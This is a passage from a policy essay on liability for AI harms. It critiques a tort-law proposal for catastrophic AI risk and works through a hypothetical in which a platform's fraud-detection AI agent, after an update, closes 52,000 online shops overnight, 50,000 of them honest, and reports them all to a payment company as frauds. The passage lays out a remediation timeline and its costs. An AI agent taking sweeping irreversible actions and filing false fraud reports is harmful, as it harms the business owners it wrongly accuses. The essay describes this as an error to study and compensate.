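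The proposal also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first, as Weil acknowledges. If a deployment like the one in his example has a 10% chance of leading to a near miss that reaches court, the firm can expect to pay 10% of a $2 billion award, or $200 million, which is a tenth of the harm it risks. A court could make up the difference by awarding $20 billion, but then the firm might be unable to pay, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

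Labs might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes basing punitive damages largely on how closely the risks of small accidents and catastrophes are correlated, so that a firm would pay most for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also prevent catastrophes. This is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to estimate yet another number that nobody knows how to measure.

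Liability has other gaps too. Weil explains in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that if one lab's progress pushes its rivals to hurry and a rival then causes a disaster, a court couldn't reasonably hold the first lab responsible. Trout would rather have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge labs according to their risk. He expects this to lead to less litigation and make it clearer to labs what they should fix. For catastrophic risks, that seems the better starting point, since an insurer can name the safeguards that would lower a lab's fee.

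### Fifty thousand closed shops

The duties for ordinary mass errors do not depend on solving the problem of catastrophes. Suppose a platform hosts online shops for small businesses and uses an AI agent service to find and close fraudulent shops. After an update, the agent closes 52,000 shops overnight, 50,000 of them honest, and reports all 52,000 to a payment company as suspected frauds.

| By | What the platform owes | What is contested |
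|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Stop the agent; pause all deletion; reopen the shops with no sign of danger; withdraw the fraud reports for those shops; tell every owner what happened | Whether to reopen shops before a person has checked them |
| Day 30 | Review and reopen the remaining honest shops; restore their data, standing and connections; pay the fixed sum; let an outsider test the repair | Whether to pay owners who lost nothing; how much the outsider may see |
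| Day 180 | Decide the claims for larger losses; repair whatever the outsider found; publish the results | Which lost sales count; whether the platform or the agent's maker bears the cost |

On day 1, about 96% of the closures are wrongful, far above the threshold for reversing a batch in most cases of ordinary fraud. The platform sets aside 3,000 shops with a specific sign of danger, 1,200 of which turn out to be honest, and reopens the other 49,000, including 200 fraudulent ones. Checking all 52,000 first would take more than 8,600 hours at ten minutes each, and honest shops would meanwhile lose customers they might never recover. The platform could instead limit what the 200 frauds could steal by delaying large payouts from the reopened shops for a few days.

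By day 30, staff have reviewed the 3,000 shops. The platform pays €50 for each day of closure without asking for receipts. If 48,800 honest shops were closed for two days and 1,200 for an average of 15, it pays

48,800 × €100 + 1,200 × €750 = €5.78 million.

An outsider then examines a random sample of 1,000 honest shops and finds that 20 still have something missing, such as their customer reviews or their place in search results. That is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, so between roughly 570 and 1,430 of the 50,000 shops probably need more work. The platform has to find all of these shops. It also has to run the corrected agent on the reopened shops, without letting it act, to make sure it won't close them again.

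Over the following months, 1,000 owners claim larger losses. If those losses average €12,000 beyond the fixed sum and each assessment costs €1,000, the total rises by €13 million to about €18.8 million. A platform with €10 million in the bank couldn't pay that, but a $50 million insurance policy could cover it if the policy includes an agent's mistakes and treats the closures as one event.

Current law would require only part of this. If the shops were on an online platform in the EU and the agent closed them for breaking its terms, the owners could demand reasons, file an internal complaint and get an outside review, but no rule would set the dates or require the €50 a day. In the United States, the platform's contract would probably let it close the shops and owe nothing.

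The platform and the agent's maker will probably still be arguing on day 180 about who caused the error, which is the "nobody's fault" problem that Hopkins and colleagues describe. The owners shouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end. Because the platform chose the agent and has the records, it should pay the owners first and then claim what it can from the maker.
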